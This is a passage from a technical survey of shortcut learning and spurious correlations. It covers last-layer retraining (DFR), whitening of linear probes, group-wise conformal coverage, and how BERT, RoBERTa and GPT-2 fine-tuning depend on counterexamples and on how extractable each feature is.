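1. Train the network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take a held-out set with group labels. Keep the whole of the smallest group and randomly drop examples from the others until all groups are the same size. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, which gives 532 images in total.
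4. Run these images through the frozen network, save their representations, and rescale each of the 2,048 numbers to mean zero and variance one.
5. Fit a new last layer to the saved representations by logistic regression.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with different random subsets, ten times in all, and average the weights.

If zᵢ is the representation of image i, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class, and m is the number of images, step 5 looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

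(1/m) · Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ · Σ |wⱼ|.

The first term is the average loss. In the balanced set, the background doesn't predict the class, so putting weight on it doesn't reduce this loss on average. The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, which helps because there are about four times as many weights as images. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

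The table compares worst-group accuracy before and after refitting with the published results for group DRO.

| Data set | ERM | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO, although it needs group labels only for the validation set. Like group DRO, DFR lowers average accuracy while the correlation holds, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. Refitting also takes little compute, because the network processes each image only once. Retraining more of the network on the balanced set did not help. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

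The balanced set should consist of images that the network has not trained on. With a balanced subset of the training data, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of only 80.7% on CelebA. The network had already fitted those images, so it represented the rare ones differently from new images of the same kind. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the blond men from the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%. The counterexamples were therefore more useful for refitting the last layer than for training the whole network, though on Waterbirds the change made almost no difference.

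### What makes a representation good

Accuracy after refitting the last layer also measures how well a representation captures the intended feature. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this measure in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to find out what group DRO improves. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with early stopping for group DRO.

| Data set | ERM | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
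|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

Before refitting, group DRO does much better than ERM on the two image sets, but afterwards the methods differ by less than two points. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore comes from better weights in the last layer, and its representation of the intended feature is hardly better than ERM's. Early stopping and a strong L2 penalty, which helped group DRO so much on Waterbirds, also mainly affect the last layer.

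The choice of pre-trained model matters more. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds and found that those with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after the last layer was refitted. The relation was roughly linear after refitting and much looser before it. The best model, a large convolutional network pre-trained on a larger image collection, reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy after refitting. Average accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to the quality of the representation, but it poorly predicts whether the last layer uses that representation well.

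To separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning, Kirichenko and colleagues left out each in turn and refitted the last layer every time. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Pre-trained on ImageNet | Trained on the data set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| yes | no | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| no | yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, the network already had nearly all of the useful representation before it was trained on any Waterbirds images. This weakens Waterbirds as evidence that ordinary training on biased data learns the intended feature. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the larger image collection used for pretraining includes many of the bird species as classes, and they advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of what training adds to a representation.

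MultiNLI is a better test. Fine-tuning made both the correct label and the negation cue easier to predict from BERT's representation. A classifier fitted to the representation before fine-tuning got 37.4% on the worst group, barely above the one third expected from guessing among three classes, and one fitted after ordinary fine-tuning got 73.8%. Worst-group accuracy in predicting the negation cue rose from 69.9% to 83.6%.

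### Stronger correlations

Izmailov and colleagues did not vary the shortcut's reliability, but Kirichenko and colleagues did, using coloured digits. The task had five classes and five colours, and the small network had no pre-training. Worst-group accuracy fell as follows:

| Reliability of the colour | ERM | ERM, then DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
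| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Training without any correlation gave 94.5%. As the shortcut's reliability rises to 95%, the network's own predictions get much worse, but its representation deteriorates only slightly. Above 95%, the representation deteriorates more, though far less than you would expect from a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Part of what remains may not come from learning the intended feature, because a network trained on one kind of image often produces numbers that are useful for classifying another. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The bottom object determined the label, and the digit was the shortcut. As a control, they trained a network on the digits alone and refitted its last layer to classify the bottom objects. It reached 92.5% accuracy on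 handwritten sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks.

Networks trained on the full pictures beat this control on all three tasks when the digit was 95% or 99% reliable. When the digit was 100% reliable, only the network trained on sevens and nines clearly beat the control, scoring 99%, while refitting for clothes and vehicles recovered no more than the control did. A few counterexamples in training can therefore change the representation even when the network's predictions still follow the shortcut.

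### When refitting is not enough

Refitting the last layer can only use the features that the earlier layers produce. On Waterbirds, the network without pre-training had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%. Refitting raised it to 53.9%, little better than guessing between two classes. The 4,795 training images were too few for the network to learn about birds from scratch. Pre-training mattered much less on CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images.

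Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to features selected from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard data sets.

Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment on texture also shows a limit of retraining only the last layer. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

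Another problem is that balanced data isn't always available. Izmailov and colleagues tried to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. They couldn't balance the groups because the data contained no healthy patients with a drain. Refitting the last layer on all the validation data raised the score on the harder group of sick patients only from 68.8 to 71.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

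LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that refitting the last layer on held-out data helps even if that data is as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and found that the effect mostly disappears under controlled conditions. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately for the training and held-out data, and kept the total amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they trained the ERM model on both portions. Refitting gave significant gains only if the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and did harm if it was worse balanced.

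Methods that seem to need no group labels improve the balance indirectly. *Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), for example, refits the last layer on held-out data and, like JTT, gives more weight to examples the first model gets wrong. Apart from a factor that balances the classes, an example's weight is proportional to exp(−γ·p̂), where p̂ is the probability the first model assigned to the correct class and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of one with p̂ = 0.95.

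Hill and colleagues also found that refitting the last layer on data balanced only by class helped CelebA models whose worst-group accuracy had collapsed because the first stage used the wrong balancing method. Refitting raised their worst-group accuracy to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM model.

### Whitening the representation

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) change the representation without using group labels, then fit a *linear probe* to it. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a frozen representation, like DFR's new last layer. They start from the premise that probes usually end up with small weights, either because of an L2 penalty or because long training leads to the maximum-margin solution.

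An invented example shows why this can favour the shortcut. Suppose 100 of the numbers in a representation all record the background and one records the bird, each as +1 or −1. To produce a score of 1 from the background, the probe needs a weight of only 0.01 on each of the 100 numbers, and the squares of these weights add up to 0.01. To produce the same score from the bird, it needs a weight of 1, whose square is 1, a hundred times the total for the background.

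*Whitening* removes the difference. It rotates the representation onto uncorrelated directions and divides each by its standard deviation, so that every direction has variance one. In the example, the 100 background numbers become a single direction that costs as much to use as the bird. In general, if λₖ is the original variance along direction k and vₖ is the probe's weight on the whitened direction, the sum of squared weights on the original representation equals

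Σ vₖ² / λₖ.

Dividing by λₖ shrinks the terms for high-variance directions. A probe fitted to whitened data minimises Σ vₖ² instead. Rescaling each number separately, as in step 4 of DFR, does not whiten the data, because the 100 numbers in the example already have variance one and still vary together. Whitening can also magnify directions that are almost entirely noise, so Holstege and colleagues use adjusted estimates of the variances.

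In the simulation, the shortcut was right 90% of the time and its signal was five times as strong as the intended feature's. The probe could use about 2,000 noise values to memorise which of the 1,000 examples the shortcut got wrong. The theorem gives the weights that a maximum-margin probe approaches, after whitening, as the amount of data grows. With these settings, the intended feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the shortcut about 0.02.

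On real data, they fine-tuned ResNet50 or BERT and then fitted a class-balanced probe with an L2 penalty. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and 23.6 points over rescaling each number separately. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Adding whitening to DFR and AFR improved both methods on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two data sets.

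The method assumes that the shortcut lies in high-variance directions and the intended feature does not. Negation words may not fit that assumption, which would explain the result on MultiNLI. Whitening also does not remove other causes of shortcut reliance, such as the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described.

### Prediction sets that cover the worst group

All these methods are meant to make the model's single best answer right more often. *Conformal prediction* instead uses the output of any classifier to build a set of labels intended to contain the right one at a stated rate, say 90%. It scores labelled examples held out from training by how poorly the true label fits the model's output, for instance one minus the probability of that label. The threshold is the value that 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score does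 not exceed the threshold.

The 90% is an average over all inputs. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) measured *coverage*, the share of sets that contain the true label, separately for each group in Waterbirds and CelebA, using four pre-trained models. In the most extreme case, with an ordinary classifier on top of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions, coverage was 89% over all Waterbirds test images but only 51% for waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the examples used to set the threshold, so the average over those examples still comes to 90% if the other groups have 91% coverage.

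The remedy is a separate threshold for each group. A new image's group depends on its unknown label, so the method tries each label in turn. To decide whether "waterbird" belongs in the prediction set for an image with a land background, it uses the threshold for waterbirds on land. This raised worst-group coverage in the CLIP example from 51% to 85% without changing the model or its scores. DFR with a single shared threshold also reached 85%.

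Worst-group coverage differed by up to 36 percentage points between training methods with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 with per-group thresholds. Per-group thresholds also kept coverage similar when Octadion and colleagues fine-tuned all of ResNet50. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 52% to 74%, but the fine-tuned models' coverage differed by only 0.4 points. Because per-group thresholds are designed to aim for 90% coverage in every group, these small differences are less informative than how badly a shared threshold can fail.

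Measuring coverage alongside worst-group accuracy tests whether the model's stated uncertainty is right for the group where it makes the most mistakes. Someone who relied on the 90% figure would be misled about waterbirds on land, and neither average coverage nor accuracy would show by how much. High coverage does not mean that the model has stopped using the background, because a set containing both labels always covers the right one without identifying the bird. In the CLIP example, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, out of a possible two.

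Better training can make the prediction sets smaller. In the CLIP example with per-group thresholds, the best robust training method reduced the worst group's average set size to 1.16 labels. The best robust method also gave smaller sets than ERM in five of the six comparisons where ERM was accurate enough to include. Octadion and colleagues call this only a tendency because each comparison included so few methods.

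Per-group thresholds also require knowing the background of each new image. Octadion and colleagues tried predicting the background from the representation instead. In 30 of 34 cases, worst-group coverage stayed within two points of the result with true groups. The largest loss, about five points, was for the ordinary CLIP classifier on Waterbirds, where separate thresholds could help most.

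## BERT and RoBERTa: how many counterexamples a pre-trained language model needs

Unlike the image classifiers that largely memorised the rarest Waterbirds images, pre-trained language models can learn a lot from a few counterexamples. Two experiments from 2020 were among the first to measure how many they need. The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. Both models are *encoders*, which turn text into a representation rather than generate it. Fine-tuning adds a classifier on top and adjusts the whole model.

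### Word overlap and two test sets

The sentence pairs in MultiNLI contain another shortcut besides negation words. If every word of the second sentence (the hypothesis) also occurs in the first (the premise), the right label is usually "entailment", meaning that the second follows from the first.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that contradict it, so its reliability is 89%. An uninformative rule would be right a third of the time, because a third of all examples are entailments. But complete overlap occurs in only about 0.6% of the 393,000 training examples, and a model that got all 261 counterexamples wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy. In 133 of the counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care".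 A model can get those right by using negation as a second shortcut, without learning anything about word order.

McCoy and colleagues then built a test set called HANS, in which every pair has complete overlap but only half are entailments. It contains 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates, and covers three versions of the rule. In these examples the rule gives the wrong answer:

| Version of the rule | Premise | Hypothesis |
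|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the premise contains all the words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: the words also form an unbroken string in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: the string is also a complete grammatical unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but answered "entailment" for most of HANS. It was wrong on every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". On a sample of HANS, three linguists averaged 97% and crowd workers 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so word overlap does not explain their mistakes.

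Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a similar test for recognising paraphrases. The usual training data are the Quora Question Pairs, about 400,000 pairs of questions labelled for whether they mean the same thing. Only about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. To make harder pairs, a program swapped words or phrases of the same type, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?". A language model filtered out unnatural results, and five people judged each remaining pair. The researchers also translated sentences from Wikipedia into German and back to add paraphrases.

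BERT scored 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, compared with 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs. Only about 31% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS score to 85.0% and left its score on ordinary pairs unchanged. BERT also did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to MultiNLI, but they did not establish how many it needed.

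### Larger models and more pre-training

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues studied what models learn from the few counterexamples already in the training data (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020). They fine-tuned each model for up to 20 passes over the data and averaged its accuracy over five runs.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
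|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Both model size and the amount of pre-training affected accuracy on HANS. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, and RoBERTa-base is the same size as BERT-base. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. If the models still got nearly all the entailment pairs right, BERT-base was right on about 25% of the non-entailment pairs and RoBERTa-large on about 54%.

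On PAWS, pre-training hardly helped. Every model in the table would have scored higher by always answering "not a paraphrase".

### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues tested whether the gains on HANS came from counterexamples in MultiNLI. They sorted the non-entailment examples by word overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell steadily. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pre-trained models scored close to 50%, no better than the model without pre-training. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop.

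So pre-training had not taught the models to handle such sentences by itself. It had helped them learn from the examples in MultiNLI. But 6.4% of the data is about 25,000 examples, and Tu and colleagues counted only 727 counterexamples with complete overlap. Most of what they removed therefore had partial overlap, and the experiment does not show that the 727 would have been enough. (Their count is higher than the earlier 261, presumably because they matched words differently. A recount by Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, gave 241.)

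The results for the three parts of HANS fit this explanation. Each narrower rule is a special case of the wider one, so subtracting the narrower counts by McCoy and colleagues from the wider ones shows how many training examples resemble each part:

| Part of HANS | Examples that fit the rule | Counterexamples | Reliability | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 884 | 189 | 82% | 75.8% | 88.5% |
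| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| Subsequence | 270 | 14 | 95% | 52.7% | 63.9% |

Both models did best on the category with the most counterexamples in MultiNLI and worst on the category with the fewest. But this compares only three categories, and some may be harder than others. The next section covers whether the number of counterexamples or their share of the data matters more.

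The Quora training data contain 247 counterexamples, which are pairs with the same words but different meanings. PAWS probably requires more counterexamples than HANS because its sentences are harder. They average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and their grammar is more complex. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from one test or the other, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%.

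### Longer fine-tuning

BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levels off after about three passes through the training data, roughly when most people stop fine-tuning, but its accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth pass. Earlier work with short fine-tuning reported 53.8% on HANS for BERT-base, almost nine points below the result in the table. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) repeated the earlier procedure in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* and got 52%. Their model answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS.

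Tu and colleagues found the same delay within MultiNLI for non-entailment examples with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these examples took more than 15 passes to get close to zero, and accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind improved until about the tenth pass. Memorising the training examples would not have improved accuracy on new ones, so BERT was learning something general from them. It remained unclear why BERT did not simply memorise them, as large image classifiers often do. Training can end too early if it stops when ordinary validation accuracy levels off.

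### Multi-task learning when counterexamples are scarce

*Multi-task learning* trains one model on several data sets at once. Tu and colleagues gave each data set its own final classifier, shared the rest of the model, and minimised the sum of the average losses. To help with paraphrases, they added MultiNLI, a similar data set called SNLI, and HANS. To help with entailment, they added SNLI, the Quora pairs and PAWS.

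| Model | Test | One task | Several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | HANS | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT-base | PAWS | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS | 42.6% | 51.7% |

The gains were largest on PAWS, where counterexamples were scarcest relative to the task's difficulty. RoBERTa-base did not improve on HANS, perhaps because it was already learning what it could from the counterexamples in MultiNLI. Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by at most one point.

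The counterexamples in the Quora data mattered more than those in the added data. Leaving out HANS lowered BERT's PAWS score by only 0.6 points, and leaving out MultiNLI, an ordinary collection, lowered it by 3.6. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 Quora pairs with the same words but different meanings, about one in 1,600 training pairs, the score fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, losing most of the gain from multi-task learning. Removing either 228 random Quora pairs or the 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI lowered it only to 44.3%.

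So the other tasks helped BERT learn from counterexamples it already had. But the best PAWS score, 51.7%, was still well below the roughly 69% a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

### A surface rule and a grammatical rule

The models in these experiments differed in many ways, and the counterexamples varied in difficulty. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) controlled both more closely in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pre-trained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, three models for each amount, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion.

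They then fine-tuned every model on generated sentences whose labels fitted two rules. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the sentence contains an adjective. The other, the shortcut, was about its surface, such as whether it contains the word "the". Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 combinations. Each training set had 10,000 sentences, of which 0, 10, 30 or 100 were counterexamples to the shortcut, making it 100%, 99.9%, 99.7% or 99% reliable.

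One pair sets irregular past-tense verbs against capital letters. These simplified sentences show the design:

| Sentence | Irregular past verb | Capitalised like a title | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cats Slept | yes | yes | 1 | most of the training set |
| The cats meow | no | no | 0 | most of the training set |
| The cats slept | yes | no | 1 | counterexamples and test |
| The Cats Meow | no | yes | 0 | counterexamples and test |

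A model that has learned the grammatical rule gets the last two right, while one that relies on the capitals gets both wrong. The actual test sentences used different templates and verbs from the training sentences, so memorizing that "slept" goes with label 1 would not help.

Warstadt and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical labels on these test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule. If the two classes are the same size and have the same error rate, the score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of answers that follow the grammatical rule, so a score of 0.5 means that three in four answers follow it.

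RoBERTa-base learned the rule about verbs with 10 counterexamples. The models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed more than 30 to learn it reliably, and did so with 100. Those pre-trained on 1 million words eventually stopped following the capitals but never learned the rule about verbs. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the numbers of counterexamples tested were far apart.

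The pattern was similar across all 20 pairs:

| Words in pre-training | Counterexamples per 10,000 at which the grammatical rule overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | close to 0, with mixed results |

Models with less pre-training could usually recognise the grammatical features. As a control, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned every model on tasks with only one feature to learn. Nearly all did well, but models with less than 100 million words of pre-training had trouble with two of the grammatical features. The model pre-trained on 1 billion words could therefore identify irregular verbs, yet with 30 counterexamples it still relied on the capitals. Much of the later pre-training seems to affect which features a model uses once it can recognise them. One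 possible reason is extractability, which the next section covers.

The grammatical rule is right on every training example, so by the p = q benchmark, all the models should have followed it with 10 counterexamples.

### Limits of the evidence

In both experiments, models with more pre-training needed fewer counterexamples, but the models differed in more than the amount of text. RoBERTa's developers also improved on BERT's training procedure, and RoBERTa-base saw news and web pages, while the smaller-scale models saw only Wikipedia and books. The models pre-trained on 10 million and 1 billion words give the cleanest comparison because they had the same size and the same text sources. With the larger amount of text, the threshold fell from somewhere between 30 and 100 counterexamples to somewhere between 10 and 30.

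Chance also has a large effect. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. *UNMASK* (2026) gives BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs that are not entailments as 9.5%, plus or minus 9.8 points. We can therefore learn little from a single run about how many counterexamples a model needs. The averages over five runs are more reliable, though small differences between them may still be due to chance.

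All the models were small encoders, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and the tests were artificial. Much larger models can do better on HANS; GPT-4o got 82% without fine-tuning when Min and colleagues tested it. But size does not protect a model if the fine-tuning data contain no counterexamples. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters as BERT-large, on MultiNLI and then on generated examples in which every entailment had complete lexical overlap and no other example did. Its accuracy on the HANS lexical-overlap pairs that are not entailments fell towards zero.

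Results also vary widely between pairs of features. In the 2020 experiment, most models ignored sentence length and followed the grammatical rule even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured capital letters. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, tested later models on six of the pairs, without counterexamples and without the easy cases involving sentence length. RoBERTa-base averaged −0.37. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, pre-trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged −0.24. ELC-BERT, which has a modified design and was pre-trained on at most 100 million words, averaged 0.10. Llama 2 scored 0.93 when the choice was between a grammatical construction ("Sue is eager to sleep" as opposed to "Sue is likely to sleep") and the presence of "the", but −0.96 when it was between the form of the main verb and whether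 "the" came before "a".

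## Which of two features a fine-tuned language model uses

A pre-trained model can represent the intended feature well and still use a shortcut after fine-tuning. A classifier fitted to BERT's representation of a sentence can identify who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy. Yet BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI predicted "entailment" whenever the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two factors predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use: how extractable the intended feature is compared with the shortcut, and how much evidence against the shortcut the training data contain.

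### Extractability and evidence

With two yes-or-no features, there are four kinds of example. The intended feature always determines the label.

| Kind of example | Intended feature | Shortcut | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 1 | training and test |
| Neither | no | no | 0 | training and test |
| Shortcut-only | no | yes | 0 | a varying share of training, and test |
| Intended-only | yes | no | 1 | test only, where available |

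*Evidence* is the share of training examples that are shortcut-only. These examples are the counterexamples, and they all have label 0. If their share is e, and the other examples are divided equally between "both" and "neither", the shortcut agrees with the label on a fraction 1 − e of the data. Adding counterexamples also unbalances the classes. At e = 50%, three quarters of the examples have label 0, and a model that always answers 0 gets every counterexample right without learning either feature.

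Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by *minimum description length* (MDL), which Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had introduced for studying representations. The accuracy of a classifier shows whether a feature can be read from a representation, but not how much training that takes. MDL measures both. Imagine a sender and a receiver who have the same sentences, but only the sender knows which ones contain the feature. The sender transmits this information as follows:

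1. Divide the labels into blocks, starting with very small ones.
2. Send the first block at a cost of one bit per label.
3. Train a classifier on all the labels sent so far.
4. Use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so confident, correct predictions cost almost nothing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label, and add up the bits.

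Suppose there are 1,000 labels. For an easy feature, the classifier might assign a probability of 99% to the right label after seeing only 10 examples. The total cost is then about 24 bits. For a harder feature, it might do no better than guessing until it has seen 500 examples and then reach the same 99%. That costs about 507 bits, although both classifiers end up equally accurate. (These numbers are invented.)

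A low MDL therefore means high extractability. Lovering and colleagues divided the shortcut's MDL by the intended feature's MDL to get the *relative extractability* of the intended feature. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract than the shortcut. They updated all of the pre-trained model's parameters when training the classifier, so their measure reflects both what the model's original representation contains and how quickly the model learns a feature during fine-tuning.

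The first test used sequences of ten numbers and a small network without pre-training. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the intended feature was whether it contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and counterexamples in just 0.1% of the data eliminated the errors. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept following the shortcut even when a large part of the data contradicted it. The test covered only four intended features, and none had a ratio between 0.002 and 1.3, so it compares only extremes.

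The language experiments covered a wider range. The task was to recognise grammatical sentences, and each of 20 data sets paired a grammatical rule with a shortcut. These are three of the pairs:

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Grammatical sentence with the shortcut | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with its subject | The noun just before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
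| "Ever" appears where grammar allows it | The sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
| The object is missing after "what" | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 sentences and set the share of counterexamples at seven levels from 0% to 50%. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 (an early text-generating model from OpenAI) and T5 (a model from Google that turns one text into another). They averaged each model's test score over all seven levels, so a model that needed fewer counterexamples got a higher average. The table shows the rank correlations between this average and three measures of extractability across the 20 pairs.

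| Model | Relative extractability | MDL of the intended feature alone | MDL of the shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 |

For the first three models, comparing the difficulty of the two features predicted the result better than the difficulty of either one alone. For T5, the difficulty of the intended feature alone was the better predictor. T5 also needed more counterexamples than BERT, perhaps because the experimenters put a classifier on top of it instead of having it answer in text, as it did in pre-training.

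When the intended feature was much easier to extract, the models used it even without counterexamples. This may be why the models in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, when trained without counterexamples, ignored sentence length but followed capital letters. At the other extreme, an easy shortcut could keep a model from using a feature that it learned without difficulty when that feature was the only one available. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not get a model to use a feature that is not already easy enough to extract.

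These correlations do not establish that extractability causes the choice, because the pairs also differ in other ways, such as sentence length and grammar. A more direct test would use extra training to make a feature easier to extract, then check whether the model's choice changes.

### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with rewards instead of labels. Each prompt was a short prefix followed by the beginning of a film review, which GPT-2 had to continue. GPT-2 earned a high reward for a positive continuation if the prefix contained the intended feature, and for a negative continuation if it did not. A separate model scored how positive each text was.

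In three of the six tasks, the intended feature was harder to extract than the shortcut:

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The prefix starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A rating of at least six out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

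The last column gives the share of counterexamples at which the model earned a high reward on shortcut-only prompts. In the other three tasks, where the intended feature was the easier one, the model did well on these prompts at every share, including zero.

With 50% counterexamples, the reward on prompts that contained both features fell sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Only a quarter of the training prompts called for positive text at that point. Always writing negative text earns a high reward on every shortcut-only prompt, so the model had stopped following the dash but probably never learned to count spaces. The first two ratios are also close, with standard deviations of 0.05 each, so the order of those two tasks is weak evidence by itself.

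Prompts with only the intended feature were a harder test because training never included them. More counterexamples clearly helped on these prompts only in the task with ratings. In the other tasks, the model may have learned a separate response for each of the three combinations of features it had seen, which didn't help it with the fourth. A model can therefore do well on a test that uses only counterexamples by learning an exception instead of the intended feature.

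### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues draw a similar distinction for neural networks in general. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the correct label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it. Extractability depends on the particular pre-trained model, whereas Hermann and colleagues set availability directly by changing the data, so their experiments are better evidence of cause and effect.

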